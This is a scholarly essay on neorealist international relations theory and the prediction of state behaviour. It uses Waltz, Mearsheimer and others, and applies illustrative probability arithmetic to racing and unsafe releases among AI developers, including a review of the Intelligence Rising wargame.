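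The other part of Fearon's argument concerns probability. If a theory implies that states in general tend to do something, it must carry some probabilistic information about individual states, because the general tendency consists of what individual states do. An invented example shows why. Suppose that eight states each have a one in four chance of arming or allying against some neighbour in a given decade. On average, two of them will do so. Now one neighbour becomes dangerously strong, and the average rises to six. Write p₁ for the first state's probability of balancing, p₂ for the second's, and so on. The expected number of balancing states is the sum of these probabilities:

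E(N) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈

If the sum rises from 2 to 6, the average probability across the eight states rises from 0.25 to 0.75, even if the states influence one another, as allies do. So if all we know about a state is that it is one of the eight, its chance of balancing has tripled.

How useful this is depends on what else we know. The average of 0.75 might include one state that is almost certain to balance and another that is almost certain to stay neutral, and we can't tell from the theory which is which. Waltz's theory also contains no numbers. It implies that a dangerous concentration of power makes balancing more likely, but not by how much or how soon. That is still information about individual states, though perhaps not much. Fearon's argument also applies most directly to tendencies in what states do. Some system outcomes need only one state to act, and it could be any of them,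 so those outcomes are less closely tied to what a particular state does.

Rittberger (2004), in *Approaches to the Study of Foreign Policy Derived from International Relations Theories*, reached a similar conclusion by considering how foreign policy and international politics are related. Foreign policy is what one actor does beyond its borders, and international politics is how several such actors interact. Those interactions are made up of the actors' foreign policies, so there would be no international politics without them. Rittberger thought that Elman was "on target" and that Waltz overstated the difference between the two subjects, and set out to derive a neorealist theory of foreign policy, along with others from rival schools.

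Rittberger also acknowledged that the derivation is not straightforward and can produce more than one theory of foreign policy, so no single one is the authentic neorealist theory. One reason is that the person deriving it has to add assumptions. In Rittberger's summary of neorealism, for instance, states respond to their constraints "in a consistent and rational way", which Waltz's theory does not require. This supports Waltz, because if several theories of foreign policy are compatible with the same theory of the system, none of them follows from it alone. Fearon's claim survives, because it was only that the theory of the system contains some information about policy, which is less than a full theory of foreign policy.

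### Two meanings of "systemic"

Fearon found a second ambiguity in the word "systemic", which scholars use for theories like Waltz's. In one sense (S1), a theory is systemic if it treats states as unitary, rational actors. Each state has consistent aims and chooses its policy based on what it expects other states to do. In a stricter sense (S2), a systemic theory must also leave out the attributes of particular states, apart from their relative power.

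The definition of a domestic cause depends on which meaning of "systemic" is used. Under S1, a cause is domestic when politics inside a state leads it to choose a worse policy than a unitary, rational state would have. Under S2, a cause is domestic when differences in states' institutions, culture, economy or leaders' aims help explain why they choose different policies.

Suppose two equally powerful states, A and B, are in an arms race over a province that belongs to B. A's leaders want the province because most of the people there speak A's language. They calculate carefully what B will do and buy only the weapons they need. S1 and S2 classify this explanation of the arms race differently. Under S1 it is systemic, because two rational states are responding to each other. Under S2 it is partly domestic, because it depends on an aim that another state in A's position might not have.

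Now suppose A buys twice as many weapons as its leaders' aims require, because the army and the shipbuilding firms have agreed to support each other's budgets. This cause is domestic in either sense, because A is no longer acting as a single rational state and the bargain is a fact about A in particular. If instead A arms only because B has grown stronger, and any state in A's position would have done the same, the explanation is systemic in either sense.

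So two historians could agree on every fact about an arms race and still disagree about whether domestic politics caused it. They would need to look at cases like A's language claim, where the definitions give different results, to find out that they disagreed only about definitions. The same confusion can arise with companies. If an AI developer that is short of money rationally decides to release a model early, the explanation counts as structural under S1, but under S2 the shortage of money is an actor-level cause.

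Waltz's theory fits S2 better than S1 because it leaves out the attributes of particular states. Strictly, though, it satisfies neither, because Waltz declined to assume that states are rational. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer 2009) criticises that choice. "Systemic" theories can therefore differ considerably in what they assume about the actors. A theory that assumes rational states supports predictions about what a state will do once we know its aims and situation, while a theory that relies on selection leaves more room for a state to choose badly before selection takes effect.

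### Waltz's theory as an idealized model

Elman and Fearon both treat Waltz's theory as able, at least to some degree, to predict what states will do. Patrick Jackson argues in *The Conduct of Inquiry in International Relations* (2010) that Waltz never meant it for point predictions, meaning predictions that a particular state will do a particular thing. On this reading, the theory is what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type. A researcher makes an ideal type by exaggerating some features of the world and leaving out others, and doesn't expect to find it anywhere in its pure form. Physicists do something similar when they treat an object's mass as if it were all at one point. Showing that real objects have their mass spread out does not refute the model, though physicists can drop it if it stops being useful for explaining anything.

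Jackson draws support from Waltz's general account of theories. Waltz's 1979 book describes a theory as a mental picture of one domain of activity, which constructs a reality that nobody can say is *the* reality. Critics such as John Vasquez wanted a general law about balancing that evidence could falsify, but Jackson thinks Waltz had not offered one.

An ideal type gives the researcher a baseline to compare a particular case against. One of Jackson's examples is the Suez Crisis of 1956, when Britain and France sent troops to Egypt after it had nationalised the Suez Canal, and the United States made its two allies withdraw. The researcher first notes that, in the model's terms, there were two great powers and neither Britain nor France was one of them. The researcher then connects this to what happened, using Waltz's 1979 argument that a state can disregard an ally's views when it has little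 need of the ally's military help. The United States could protect Western Europe, which could not protect it in return.

The researcher then considers other possible causes and asks whether the outcome is imaginable without each one. If the outcome would have happened anyway, the factor was incidental. If the outcome depended on a factor that belongs to a general model, such as the two-power structure in Waltz's, Jackson calls that factor an adequate cause. If it depended on something peculiar to the case, the cause is coincidental. Jackson asks, for example, whether the United States would have been more accommodating over Suez if the allies had followed different norms of consultation before the troops went in. Those norms might be another adequate cause, but someone would first have to provide a general account of how norms affect what states do. In the dispute over American nuclear weapons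 in Germany in the 1980s, Jackson asks whether a Democratic president would have deployed them as a Republican did. If not, the president's party was a coincidental cause.

When a state fails to balance, a researcher who follows this method looks for what interfered in that case rather than treating the failure as refuting the model. Jackson also thinks it pointless to count how often states have balanced over the centuries. On this view, whether balances formed in feudal Europe or ancient China has no bearing on how well the model helps us understand the cases to which Waltz applied it.

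This makes sense of much in Waltz, including his refusal in 1996 to infer particular events from a theory. But if the model cannot be false, it can only be judged by whether it is useful, and Jackson says there are no fixed rules for this, only the practical sense of scholars who know the case. A determined defender of the model will nearly always find some peculiarity to explain why a state did not balance. The method also starts from an outcome that has already happened. It can help explain why the United States could safely overrule its allies in 1956, but it would have given someone in 1955 little help in estimating the odds of that happening.

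It is also doubtful that Waltz consistently held the view Jackson describes. He advised testing the theory on hard cases, which would be odd if evidence could not count against it. Humphreys (2013), in *Applying Jackson's methodological ideal-types*, concludes that Jackson's categories help expose inconsistencies in Waltz's approach but do not fully justify Jackson's classification of him. A reviewer in a 2010 symposium on the book likewise denied that *Theory of International Politics* supports Jackson's account. Banks and O'Mahoney (2010), in the same symposium, were more sympathetic, pointing out that scholars value models such as the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons for how much they explain in a given case, whether or not they are true in general.

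One can accept much of this without adopting Weber's philosophy. Humphreys argues in *The heuristic application of explanatory theories in international relations* that scholars typically use theories to guide their accounts of particular episodes rather than inferring those accounts from general laws. A historian may look for signs of balancing because of Waltz, and find them, without having deduced from his theory that they would be there. Many scholars do work this way, but one can still think that the theory also implies general tendencies that evidence could count against.

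### Disagreements about words and disagreements about states

One way to tell whether two sides disagree only about a word is to replace it with each side's definition. If they would then give the same odds on what a state will do, and would change those odds in response to the same evidence, their disagreement was only about the word.

Much of the dispute over whether neorealism is a theory of foreign policy disappears under this test. Waltz accepts that neorealism explains some foreign policy but leaves much of it out. Fearon calls any such theory a theory of foreign policy, while Waltz reserves the term for theories that explain more. Whether Walt's theory of threats refines neorealism or is a new theory is also largely a question of labels. So is the choice between S1 and S2, as long as people say which they mean.

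How strongly the system constrains states is an empirical question that historical evidence can help answer. Waltz thinks external pressure seldom dominates. Someone who thinks it usually does will give different odds on what a great power will do when a rival grows stronger. If similarly placed states adopted the same policy nine times out of ten, we could usually predict a state's policy from its position. If they did so half the time, we would have to look inside each state, as Waltz advises.

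A definition also cannot settle whether anyone can add domestic causes in an orderly way. A scholar could answer Waltz's complaint about collections of variables by stating in advance when public opinion outweighs an external danger, and then being right about new cases.

Jackson and Fearon also disagree about what evidence should change our minds, so their dispute is not only about words. Suppose that in case after case, seven of a rising power's eight neighbours do nothing about it. If Fearon is right that a general tendency carries information about individual states, this record is evidence against the claim that states tend to balance, and we should think it less likely that the next state will. For Jackson, the record is no reason to change the model, and the researcher has to explain each of the many cases separately.

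## When outcomes can be predicted without predicting choices

Waltz gave up any claim to predict what a particular state will do, but kept the claim that his theory explains what happens in the system as a whole. Mearsheimer, whose own theory also starts from anarchy, thinks Waltz cannot keep one without the other. The argument runs as follows:

1. System outcomes, such as major wars and balances of power, result mainly from what the great powers do.
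2. Waltz's theory cannot predict what the great powers will do, because it allows them to act recklessly much of the time.
3. The theory is therefore unlikely to predict the outcomes reliably.

Mearsheimer calls a state reckless when it ignores what it knows, often because an interest group or a leader at home has pushed it into a bad policy. Such a state may do too little to defend itself or too much to expand. A state that misjudges an enemy because it cannot see the enemy's strength can still be rational.

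The same objection would apply to anyone who forecasts falling safety standards across the AI industry but declines to forecast what any one company will do.

### Coalitions that came late or not at all

Mearsheimer's main examples are two periods when the great powers let a rival grow. Between 1862 and 1870 they failed to balance effectively against Prussia, and Bismarck won three wars that turned Prussia into Germany and shifted the European balance of power. In the 1930s Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to balance effectively against Germany, and Hitler then conquered much of Europe.

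Waltz could answer that a coalition eventually formed and Germany lost. Mearsheimer argues that if Hitler had not invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany would still have controlled much of Europe, including France. Even with the invasion, Germany came close to knocking the Soviet Union out of the war that autumn, which would have left it dominating the continent. Mearsheimer also borrows three cases from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera in which no effective coalition stopped the strongest power: the Romans, China's Ch'in dynasty, and the United States, which came to dominate the Americas in the nineteenth century.

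The 1860s only slightly weaken Waltz's theory. Prussia became much stronger but did not come to dominate Europe, so the outcome stayed within the range the theory allows. The 1930s are a harder case for the theory. A forecaster in 1935 could have correctly predicted that no state would gain lasting control of Europe, but that prediction might well have failed if Hitler had been more patient.

Mearsheimer makes a similar argument about how often wars occur. Waltz holds that a system with several great powers is more prone to war than one with two, and Europe had several in 1914 and in 1939. But it also had several from 1815 to 1914, when the great powers fought only four wars among themselves, none nearly as deadly as the world wars. By Waltz's standards, Germany's two attempts to dominate Europe were foolish. Mearsheimer infers that a shrewder leader, such as Bismarck, would have kept the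 peace in 1914 or 1939, and that German domestic politics explains the wars better than the number of great powers does.

If that is right, replacing one government would have changed a system outcome, which is what a structural claim denies. Waltz could reply, much as in the avalanche comparison, that a Europe of several armed powers was prone to war, whichever government started it. But those conditions lasted from 1871 to 1914 without a war between great powers, so predicting when war would come required knowing about the particular governments involved.

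Mearsheimer also concedes in a note that Waltz's theory allows for rational states as well as reckless ones, and that coalitions could not form without some rational states. The theory should be able to predict how those rational states will act, so the second step of the argument is a little too strong. Much depends on how many rational states there are and how many it takes to stop an aggressor.

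The last step does not hold in general. A life insurer cannot predict which of its customers will die next year, but it can forecast the number of claims quite closely because it has many customers and their deaths are mostly independent. Great powers are few and watch each other constantly, so a defender of Waltz needs another reason to think that outcomes are more predictable than choices, and the reason Waltz himself gives is selection.

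### Selection among states

We can predict that most restaurants still open after ten years will be covering their costs, without knowing which of this year's new restaurants will last. If states that behave badly "fall by the wayside" (Waltz's phrase, quoted by Mearsheimer) as reliably as restaurants that lose money, a theory can describe how the surviving states will behave even though any government can still act foolishly.

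This works only if badly behaved actors lose influence faster than new ones appear. Fearon objected in 1998 that states have rarely died in the last 500 years. Some have, particularly small ones (Prussia annexed the kingdom of Hanover in 1866). But great powers usually survive even a crushing defeat, whereas a bankrupt restaurant owner seldom gets the same premises back. Germany, for example, lost a world war in 1918 and started another 21 years later.

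Defeat could still improve conduct if states learned from their own defeats or those of others. But Mearsheimer reports that Waltz said at a 2008 conference that "state learning is not impressive". Mearsheimer also finds nothing in Waltz's writings to suggest that states have become more strategic over time, and adds that where reckless states are common, socialization may spread recklessness. Since states rarely die and, by Waltz's account, learn slowly, selection can do little to improve their conduct.

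Selection is even harder to use in defense of the balance of power, because the punishment for aggression usually comes from a coalition of other states. Mearsheimer doubts that such a coalition will form in time, so we cannot show that aggressors fail by assuming that one will.

Even where selection operates, it may not favour the conduct Waltz recommends. He thinks a sensible state will seek a moderate amount of power and rely on balancing. Mearsheimer argues that a sensible state surrounded by potentially reckless ones should want much more, because reckless states are hard to deter and reckless allies may not come to its aid. He suggests that the states Germany threatened would have done better to launch a preventive war in 1936, despite the losses, than to let Hitler grow stronger. A careful AI company could reason similarly about careless rivals and race to stay ahead of them. Which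 conduct succeeds depends on who else is in the system, and that is partly a fact about the actors.

### Selection among companies

Companies disappear far more often than states. They run out of money, larger firms buy them, and investors replace managers whose strategy is failing. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes two such pressures in AI. Training the most advanced models takes so much computing power that start-ups may be unable to keep competing without a larger partner, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, or Amazon and Alphabet for Anthropic. Talented researchers also prefer to work where the most exciting advances are happening, so a developer that falls behind can lose the people it needs to catch up. The rise of new rivals to Google DeepMind shows that the leader's advantage in attracting researchers is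 not overwhelming.

So selection is probably stronger among AI developers than among great powers, but it doesn't necessarily favour carelessness. A business that buys a model will notice if it leaks customer records and may switch to another developer, in which case safety work pays for itself. Selection favours less safety only where safety work costs more than it earns. This is most likely when the harm falls on people who are not customers, or when nobody can tell a careful developer from a careless one until much later. If a developer caused a catastrophe, losing customers afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

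Selection also takes time. A frontier developer with rich backers can lose money for years and may release several generations of models in that time, even if it is unusually careful or unusually reckless. When selection does remove companies, each survivor has a larger share of the field's talent and computing power. We may then know more about how a typical survivor behaves, but the outcome depends more on what each one decides.

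### How separate choices add up

Some outcomes require only one of several actors to behave in a certain way, so they can be close to certain even when each actor's choice is in doubt. This is another reply to Mearsheimer, and it doesn't depend on actors dying out or learning.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a certain harm occurs if any AI developer makes an unsafe release during some period, and that each developer does so with probability 0.4, independently of the others. (These figures are for illustration and estimate nothing.) The harm fails to occur only if every one of the n developers avoids an unsafe release, so the risk is

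R = 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

If each of five developers has an independent 40 per cent chance of making an unsafe release, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. A forecaster should expect any particular developer not to make an unsafe release, but be almost sure that at least one of the five will. The outcome is predictable even though the individual choices are not, so the step that Mearsheimer relies on fails here.

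Now suppose that one of the five developers gives up unsafe releases completely. The risk from the remaining four is 87 per cent, only about five percentage points lower than before. With two developers, the same decision would have lowered the risk from 64 to 40 per cent. With one, it would have lowered the risk from 40 per cent to zero, so forecasting the harm would have meant forecasting that company's choice.

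The forecaster in this example does not need to know which developers will be careless, but still needs to know something about developers in general. The 0.4 is a claim about what they tend to do, as we would expect from Fearon's argument about probabilities.

Other harms grow with the number of actors who contribute to them, as the loss of privacy may grow with the number of companies that collect personal data. If each of the five developers again has a 0.4 chance of contributing, two will contribute on average, or 1.6 if one developer drops out. One company's restraint removes a fifth of the expected harm. Harms of this kind are predictable mainly in large groups. With 100 developers, there is about a 97 per cent chance that between 30 and 50 per cent of them will contribute. With five, the share falls in that range only if exactly two contribute, which has about a 35 per cent chance.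 Since only a few companies train models at the frontier, the law of large numbers does little to make forecasts about the average frontier developer more reliable.

Other harms may depend on the leader alone, for instance if only the most capable model could cause them. The risk is then 40 per cent however many rivals the leader has, and whether or not those rivals show restraint. Restraint by the leader removes the risk, but it returns to 40 per cent if a follower with the same habits takes the lead. Mearsheimer is right about such harms, because nobody can forecast the outcome better than they can forecast what the leader will do.

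He is also partly right about balancing, which usually needs several states to act well at once. Suppose that four states face an aggressor and that each does its part with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If any one of them could stop the aggressor alone, the aggressor would fail 99 per cent of the time. If it takes three of them, the figure is 65 per cent, and if it takes all four, it is 24 per cent. Stopping Germany in the 1930s seems closer to needing three or four states than one, so a theory that predicts each state's choice fairly well could still predict that outcome poorly.

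### Choices that move together

The figure of 92 per cent depends on the assumption that the developers' choices are independent. That is a strange assumption for a structural claim, in which the same pressure is supposed to act on all of them.

Suppose instead that the industry has rushed years and calm years, equally often. In a rushed year each developer makes an unsafe release with probability 0.7, and in a calm year with probability 0.1. The average for each developer is still 0.4. But the chance that at least one of the five makes an unsafe release is now 70 per cent, because in calm years there is a good chance that none does. If one developer holds back throughout, the risk falls only to 67 per cent. Someone who could tell which kind of year was coming would predict the outcome much better, since the risk is above 99 per cent in a rushed year and 41 per cent in a calm one. Here, knowing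 the state of competition would be more useful than knowing any company's character, which is roughly what Waltz would say.

In the extreme case, all five developers always do the same thing. The risk is then 40 per cent however many developers there are, and the effect of one developer's restraint depends on why they act alike. If they share a common cause, such as investors who demand faster releases, one company that resists its investors doesn't change what the other four do, and the risk stays at 40 per cent. If the other four copy the first, its restraint removes the risk. A record of the five behaving identically isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

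Even people with the best intentions can take too many risky actions when they decide independently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who care only about the common good, each of whom could undertake an initiative alone. If each acts on its own judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than is best, because only one agent needs to overestimate its benefits. The entry *Unilateralist’s curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the examples of leaked information about weapons technology and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. It adds that such an initiative becomes more likely as more agents decide privately.

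The same arithmetic applies to releasing AI models. If five developers each hold a copy of a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising the danger, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 41 per cent. If they agreed to release it only when a majority thought it safe, at least three would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is less than 1 per cent. The agreement reduces the risk without making any developer wiser or better motivated, because each company's decision depends on what the others think. The Forum's entry similarly recommends group decisions, deliberation and a norm of deference.

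### When one actor's restraint changes the risk

For harms that any one unsafe release can cause, there is a simple expression for how much one developer achieves by giving up unsafe releases. Call the developer i. If the choices are independent and the others carry on as before, the risk falls by

ΔR = pᵢ × Qᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that developer i would otherwise have made an unsafe release, and Qᵢ is the probability that none of the others makes one. With five developers at 0.4, this is 0.4 × 0.13, or about 0.05. Restraint matters only in the cases where this developer would have caused the harm and nobody else would have.

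Having many substitutes, meaning other developers who could cause the same harm, makes Qᵢ smaller but not necessarily small. Suppose each of the five developers has a 1 per cent chance of an unsafe release in a given year. The yearly risk is then 4.9 per cent, and it falls to 3.9 per cent if one of them holds back. This is a drop of only one percentage point, but it removes about a fifth of the risk, so it would be misleading to claim that one company makes hardly any difference. Over a long period, the claim becomes true. If nothing else changed for fifty years, the cumulative risk would be about 92 per cent with five developers and 87 per cent with four. One company's restraint would then mostly delay the harm, but the delay could still be very valuable if people used it to make AI safer.

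It also matters which developer holds back. If one careless developer has a 0.8 probability of causing harm and four careful ones have a probability of 0.05 each, the total risk is 84 per cent. Making one of the careful developers perfectly safe lowers the total to 83 per cent, while making the careless one perfectly safe lowers it to 19 per cent. When the harm comes from the least careful developer, improvements by the others do little to reduce the risk, and a structural claim that treats developers as interchangeable would not identify the one creating most of it. Such a claim would still be right if another careless firm were always ready to take that developer's place.

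The expression for ΔR assumes that the other developers carry on as before. Under strong selection they may not, because a developer that slows down loses customers and staff to faster rivals. In the example of five developers at 0.4, if one gives up unsafe releases and the other four hurry to take its business, raising their probabilities to 0.45 each, the risk is 91 per cent and most of the benefit is lost. If their probabilities rose above about 0.47, the restraint would increase the risk. But rivals may also relax when competition eases, or adopt the careful company's methods. If their probabilities fell to 0.3, the risk would fall to 76 per cent, about three times the improvement that the simple calculation gives.

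A structural claim says that an outcome would tend to come about even with different actors. This is most plausible where many developers could cause the harm, each is fairly likely to, and any that holds back falls behind the rest. It is least plausible where only one or two companies could cause the harm, or where other developers would follow one that held back. Even where the claim is most plausible, agreement among all the developers reduces the risk more than restraint by one. If five developers each lowered their probability of causing the harm from 0.4 to 0.1, the risk that at least one would cause it would fall from 92 to 41 per cent.

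Which of these descriptions fits AI is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the harm. A model that helps people write convincing scams has many substitutes, but if a harm requires the most capable model in the world, that model has no substitute for a while.

### Running the race again with different players

A game lets researchers repeat the competition between AI developers with different people in charge, which they cannot do with the real competition. Gruetzemacher and three colleagues studied Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to build very advanced AI. Three facilitators ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with eight to twelve players. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others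 have chosen, and they may keep some moves secret. They also decide how to divide their research between making AI more capable and making it safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report several patterns that recurred with different players. When the teams made all their research public, the technology companies almost always raced. Companies close to the most advanced AI tended to ignore safety until the very end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and defections were common in those games. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many of the players knew about AI safety beforehand and some had spent the game lecturing others about it.

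Other choices varied more. Governments competed directly, rather than through companies, in a large minority of games. China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories in about a third of the more recent games. Nuclear weapons were used in a few games. Players acted very differently in the role of a newly elected Republican president. Someone who had watched 42 games could have predicted a race in the next one with some confidence, but could only have guessed whether there would be an invasion.

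But the designers wrote much of the race into the rules. In the game, companies race ahead unless governments act. The designers gave the teams victory conditions, and they describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. When more than one team deploys the most advanced AI, each rolls dice separately for safety, and a single unsafe system causes a bad ending for everyone. The invented example with five developers uses the same rule, and the finding that crowded endings tend to go badly follows almost directly from it. Likewise, the American team nationalises companies less often than the Chinese team partly because the facilitators make the American team pass extra checks.

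The record of the games is also limited. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many moves, and then wrote the paper with a fourth colleague. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They filled in a standard form for only 17 of the 43 games. Their recollections are not independent, because they regularly compared notes. They give no count for most of the patterns.

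No team delayed, and this is more informative than the racing because the rules allowed delay and the facilitators pointed that out. But the teams had victory conditions to meet, the game was about to end, and nobody outside the room would suffer if they were wrong. A real company expects to face its customers, regulators and employees afterward.

A different exercise suggests how widely choices can vary within one situation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. The scenario involved no race to win, and participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they favoured an assertive response, possibly including moves to forestall Chinese action around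 Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China, and they thought it would be very hard to do both. The officials' position was the same in either case, so a forecaster would have needed to know whom they believed responsible. Four sessions are certainly too few to show trends, which RAND intends to look for only after many more.

To test whether the structure of Intelligence Rising produces the race, someone would have to change the rules and keep the same kind of players. They could drop the victory conditions, for example, or let customers leave a company after an unsafe release. The designers made one large change in 2023 by adding policies for governing advanced AI that players could pursue. The paper excludes those games, but we would learn more from comparing how often companies raced with and without the new policies than from another 43 games under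 the old rules.

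## Predictions about named states and the actor-level causes added to them

Scholars who reason from structure have made forecasts about particular states, and enough time has passed to check some of them. Waltz made several. *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, published in 1993, names the countries he thought might become great powers after the Soviet Union collapsed. Waltz combined his theory with facts about growth rates, public opinion and nuclear technology, so in his own terms the article is an analysis.

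### What Waltz expected of Germany, Japan and China

Waltz wrote that Japan, China, and either Germany or a Western European state might become great powers within ten or twenty years. He thought a country with less than half the economic capability of the leading state could compete militarily, as long as it wanted only to deter attacks, because nuclear states don't need to match each other's arsenals.

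By Waltz's figures, Japan's output was about 60 per cent of America's, enough for it to become a great power, and he argued that it would choose to become one. He regarded a country's choice not to be a great power when it could be one as a structural anomaly, and therefore hard to sustain. China was growing fast, North Korea might be building a bomb, and trade quarrels with the United States gave Japan reason to doubt American protection. The obstacles were political, and he expected them to weaken as memories of the Second World War faded. He thought both Japan and Germany would very likely become nuclear powers, and he doubted that anyone would attack them to prevent it, the way Israel had attacked Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1981.

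Waltz predicted that China would be a great power within ten years if it kept an effective government and allowed its people some economic freedom. He also expected NATO to fade because it had lost its enemy, and he expected other states to distance themselves from the United States. Germany would move closer to Eastern Europe and Russia, and Russia would move closer to Germany and Japan.

| What Waltz expected in 1993 | What had happened by 2026 |
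|---|---|
| China becomes a great power | China has had the world's second-largest economy since 2010, and has built a large modern navy and a growing nuclear force |
| Japan becomes a great power, very probably with nuclear weapons | Japan has raised its military spending but has no nuclear weapons and still relies on its American alliance |
| Germany or a united Western Europe becomes a great power | Germany has no nuclear weapons, and the European Union has a common currency but no common army |
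| NATO fades | NATO has grown from 16 members to 32 |
| Other states edge away from the United States | China and Russia have moved closer together against it, while Germany and Japan remain its allies |

The forecast about China was a good one, though much of it rested on arithmetic. Waltz pointed out that an economy growing by 8 per cent a year doubles in nine years. He then inferred from his theory that a state with such an economy would come to want matching military power. The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?* similarly forecasts that if China's economy keeps growing briskly for a few decades, the United States will again face a potential equal and great-power politics will return.

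Japan is the more instructive case because slow growth can't explain why it has no nuclear weapons. Its economy stagnated after the early 1990s, which Waltz only partly foresaw when he predicted that an ageing population would bring Japan's growth closer to America's. But by his own standard Japan was rich enough to build nuclear weapons in 1993, and Pakistan and North Korea have built them with far smaller economies.

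One of Waltz's own historical parallels should have made him more cautious. He wrote that the United States was already a great power economically at the end of the nineteenth century but chose not to be one militarily. That supposedly unstable choice lasted for decades. In 1918, American pilots were still flying French aircraft, and the army depended on French and British guns.

The American strategist Herman Kahn had already forecast a nuclear Japan in 1970. Etel Solingen, a political scientist, reviewed the failure of such forecasts in *The Perils of Prediction* (2010). Solingen attributes nuclear restraint to an actor-level cause. Leaders who stake their political survival on trade and foreign investment have reason to avoid a weapons programme that would alarm their partners, while leaders who rely on protected industries and the armed forces have less to lose. Japan's governments after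 1945 depended heavily on exports and growth. A structural realist can reply that the American alliance gave Japan the protection it would otherwise have had to provide for itself, which may be true, but Waltz knew about the alliance when he forecast a nuclear Japan in 1993.

### Errors of direction, identity and timing

The errors in these forecasts don't all count equally against the theory. A forecaster makes an error of direction when events move the opposite way from the forecast, an error of identity when the expected kind of event happens but involves a different actor, and an error of timing when it happens on a different date.

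The forecast about NATO has so far been wrong about the direction of change, since the alliance doubled its membership. Japan's conduct is harder to classify. Waltz wrote that China would dominate its region unless Japan responded to China's growing power, and Japan has recently responded by increasing its military spending. But it is arming alongside the United States, whereas Waltz expected the two countries to drift apart.

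Naming the wrong actor weakens a structural claim less, because such a claim doesn't depend on who the actors are. If Waltz had written only that at least one large state would build up its strength against the United States, China would have proved him right. He also named Germany and Japan, which made his forecast riskier because it then depended on both countries' internal politics. He knew those politics mattered, and compared the Japanese public's reluctance to that of the US Congress a century earlier, which had held back presidents who wanted larger forces. But he wrongly expected the Japanese public's reluctance to give way soon.

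Timing is the hardest thing for structural theory to predict. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that a new balance would form against the United States but that theory could not predict when, since the timing would depend on conditions within and among states. In 1993 he had already explained that the balance was forming slowly because the United States still had benefits to offer and some countries had grown used to an easy life while it carried much of their burden.

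The delay may also have occurred because America's richest potential rivals were fellow democracies with little fear of it. Waltz rejected this explanation. He argued that no state can be sure a friend will not become an enemy when there is no authority above states, and that changes inside states, however widespread, do not end this anarchy. He was right that states cannot be sure, but governments act on what they think is likely, and German and Japanese governments have evidently thought an American attack too unlikely to prepare for.

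A forecast without a date can look impossible to test, but we can test it if the forecaster gives even a rough rate. Suppose one analyst had said in 1993 that Japan had a 10 per cent chance of building nuclear weapons in any given year, and another had said 2 per cent. (Waltz gave no such figures.) If each year's chance is independent of the others, the probability that Japan would still have none after 33 years is

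0.90³³ ≈ 0.03 for the first analyst, and 0.98³³ ≈ 0.51 for the second.

Japan's restraint is about seventeen times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. So a long wait is evidence against the claim that strong pressure will soon produce an event, but it hardly counts against the claim that weak pressure will produce one eventually. A prediction with no date can't be proved wrong, but it gives a government or an investor very little to act on.

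Forecasters also need to agree on what would count as the event. Lind (2024) observes that after four decades of Chinese growth, scholars and policymakers still dispute what kind of international system is emerging. Some think the United States remains the only superpower, some see China as its equal, and others see several great powers. On either of the last two views, much of what Waltz expected in 2000 has happened, with China in the leading role, but on the first it has not happened yet.

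### Schroeder's evidence that states often did not balance

*Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), by the diplomatic historian Paul Schroeder, tests the theory against European history from 1648 to 1945, the period neorealists draw on most. Schroeder found that threatened states often did something other than balance. Some hid, by declaring neutrality or simply hoping the danger would pass. Others joined the stronger side, which scholars call bandwagoning. Some tried to transcend the conflict by getting the powers to agree on rules and institutions that would settle it.

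The wars against Napoleon are one of Waltz's main examples of a successful coalition, but several members of that coalition had earlier sided with France. Spain was France's ally from 1796 until Napoleon turned on it in 1808. Russia fought France, lost, and became its ally in 1807. In 1812 Prussia and Austria both supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. Only Britain opposed France almost throughout. All these states were on the winning side by 1814, as Waltz would expect. But an observer in 1807 who used his theory to predict the next move of any continental power would often have been wrong.

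Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied in *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995) that this evidence does not refute neorealism, because the theory doesn't require every threatened state to balance at every moment. A weak state next to a strong one may have no better option than to hide or to join it (bandwagoning), and this too is a response to its position in the system. But if balancing, hiding and bandwagoning are all responses to structure, knowing the structure doesn't help us say which one a state will choose. Schroeder answered in the same issue of *International Security* and was not persuaded.

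How strongly Schroeder's cases count against neorealism depends on what neorealists claim. The cases are strong evidence against the claim that most threatened states balance promptly. They hardly bear on the weaker claim that no state keeps control of Europe for long, since Napoleon and Hitler both lost. A third claim, between these in strength, is that a dangerous concentration of power makes balancing more likely. To test it, someone would have to compare threatened states with similar states that faced no threat, so a list of threatened states that failed to balance isn't enough.

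### Offensive and defensive realism

Structural realists also disagree about how dangerous anarchy is, so they can make different predictions about a named state even when they agree on its position. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, describes two theories of foreign policy that grew out of neorealism. Both start from the assumption that states are unitary, rational actors that want security.

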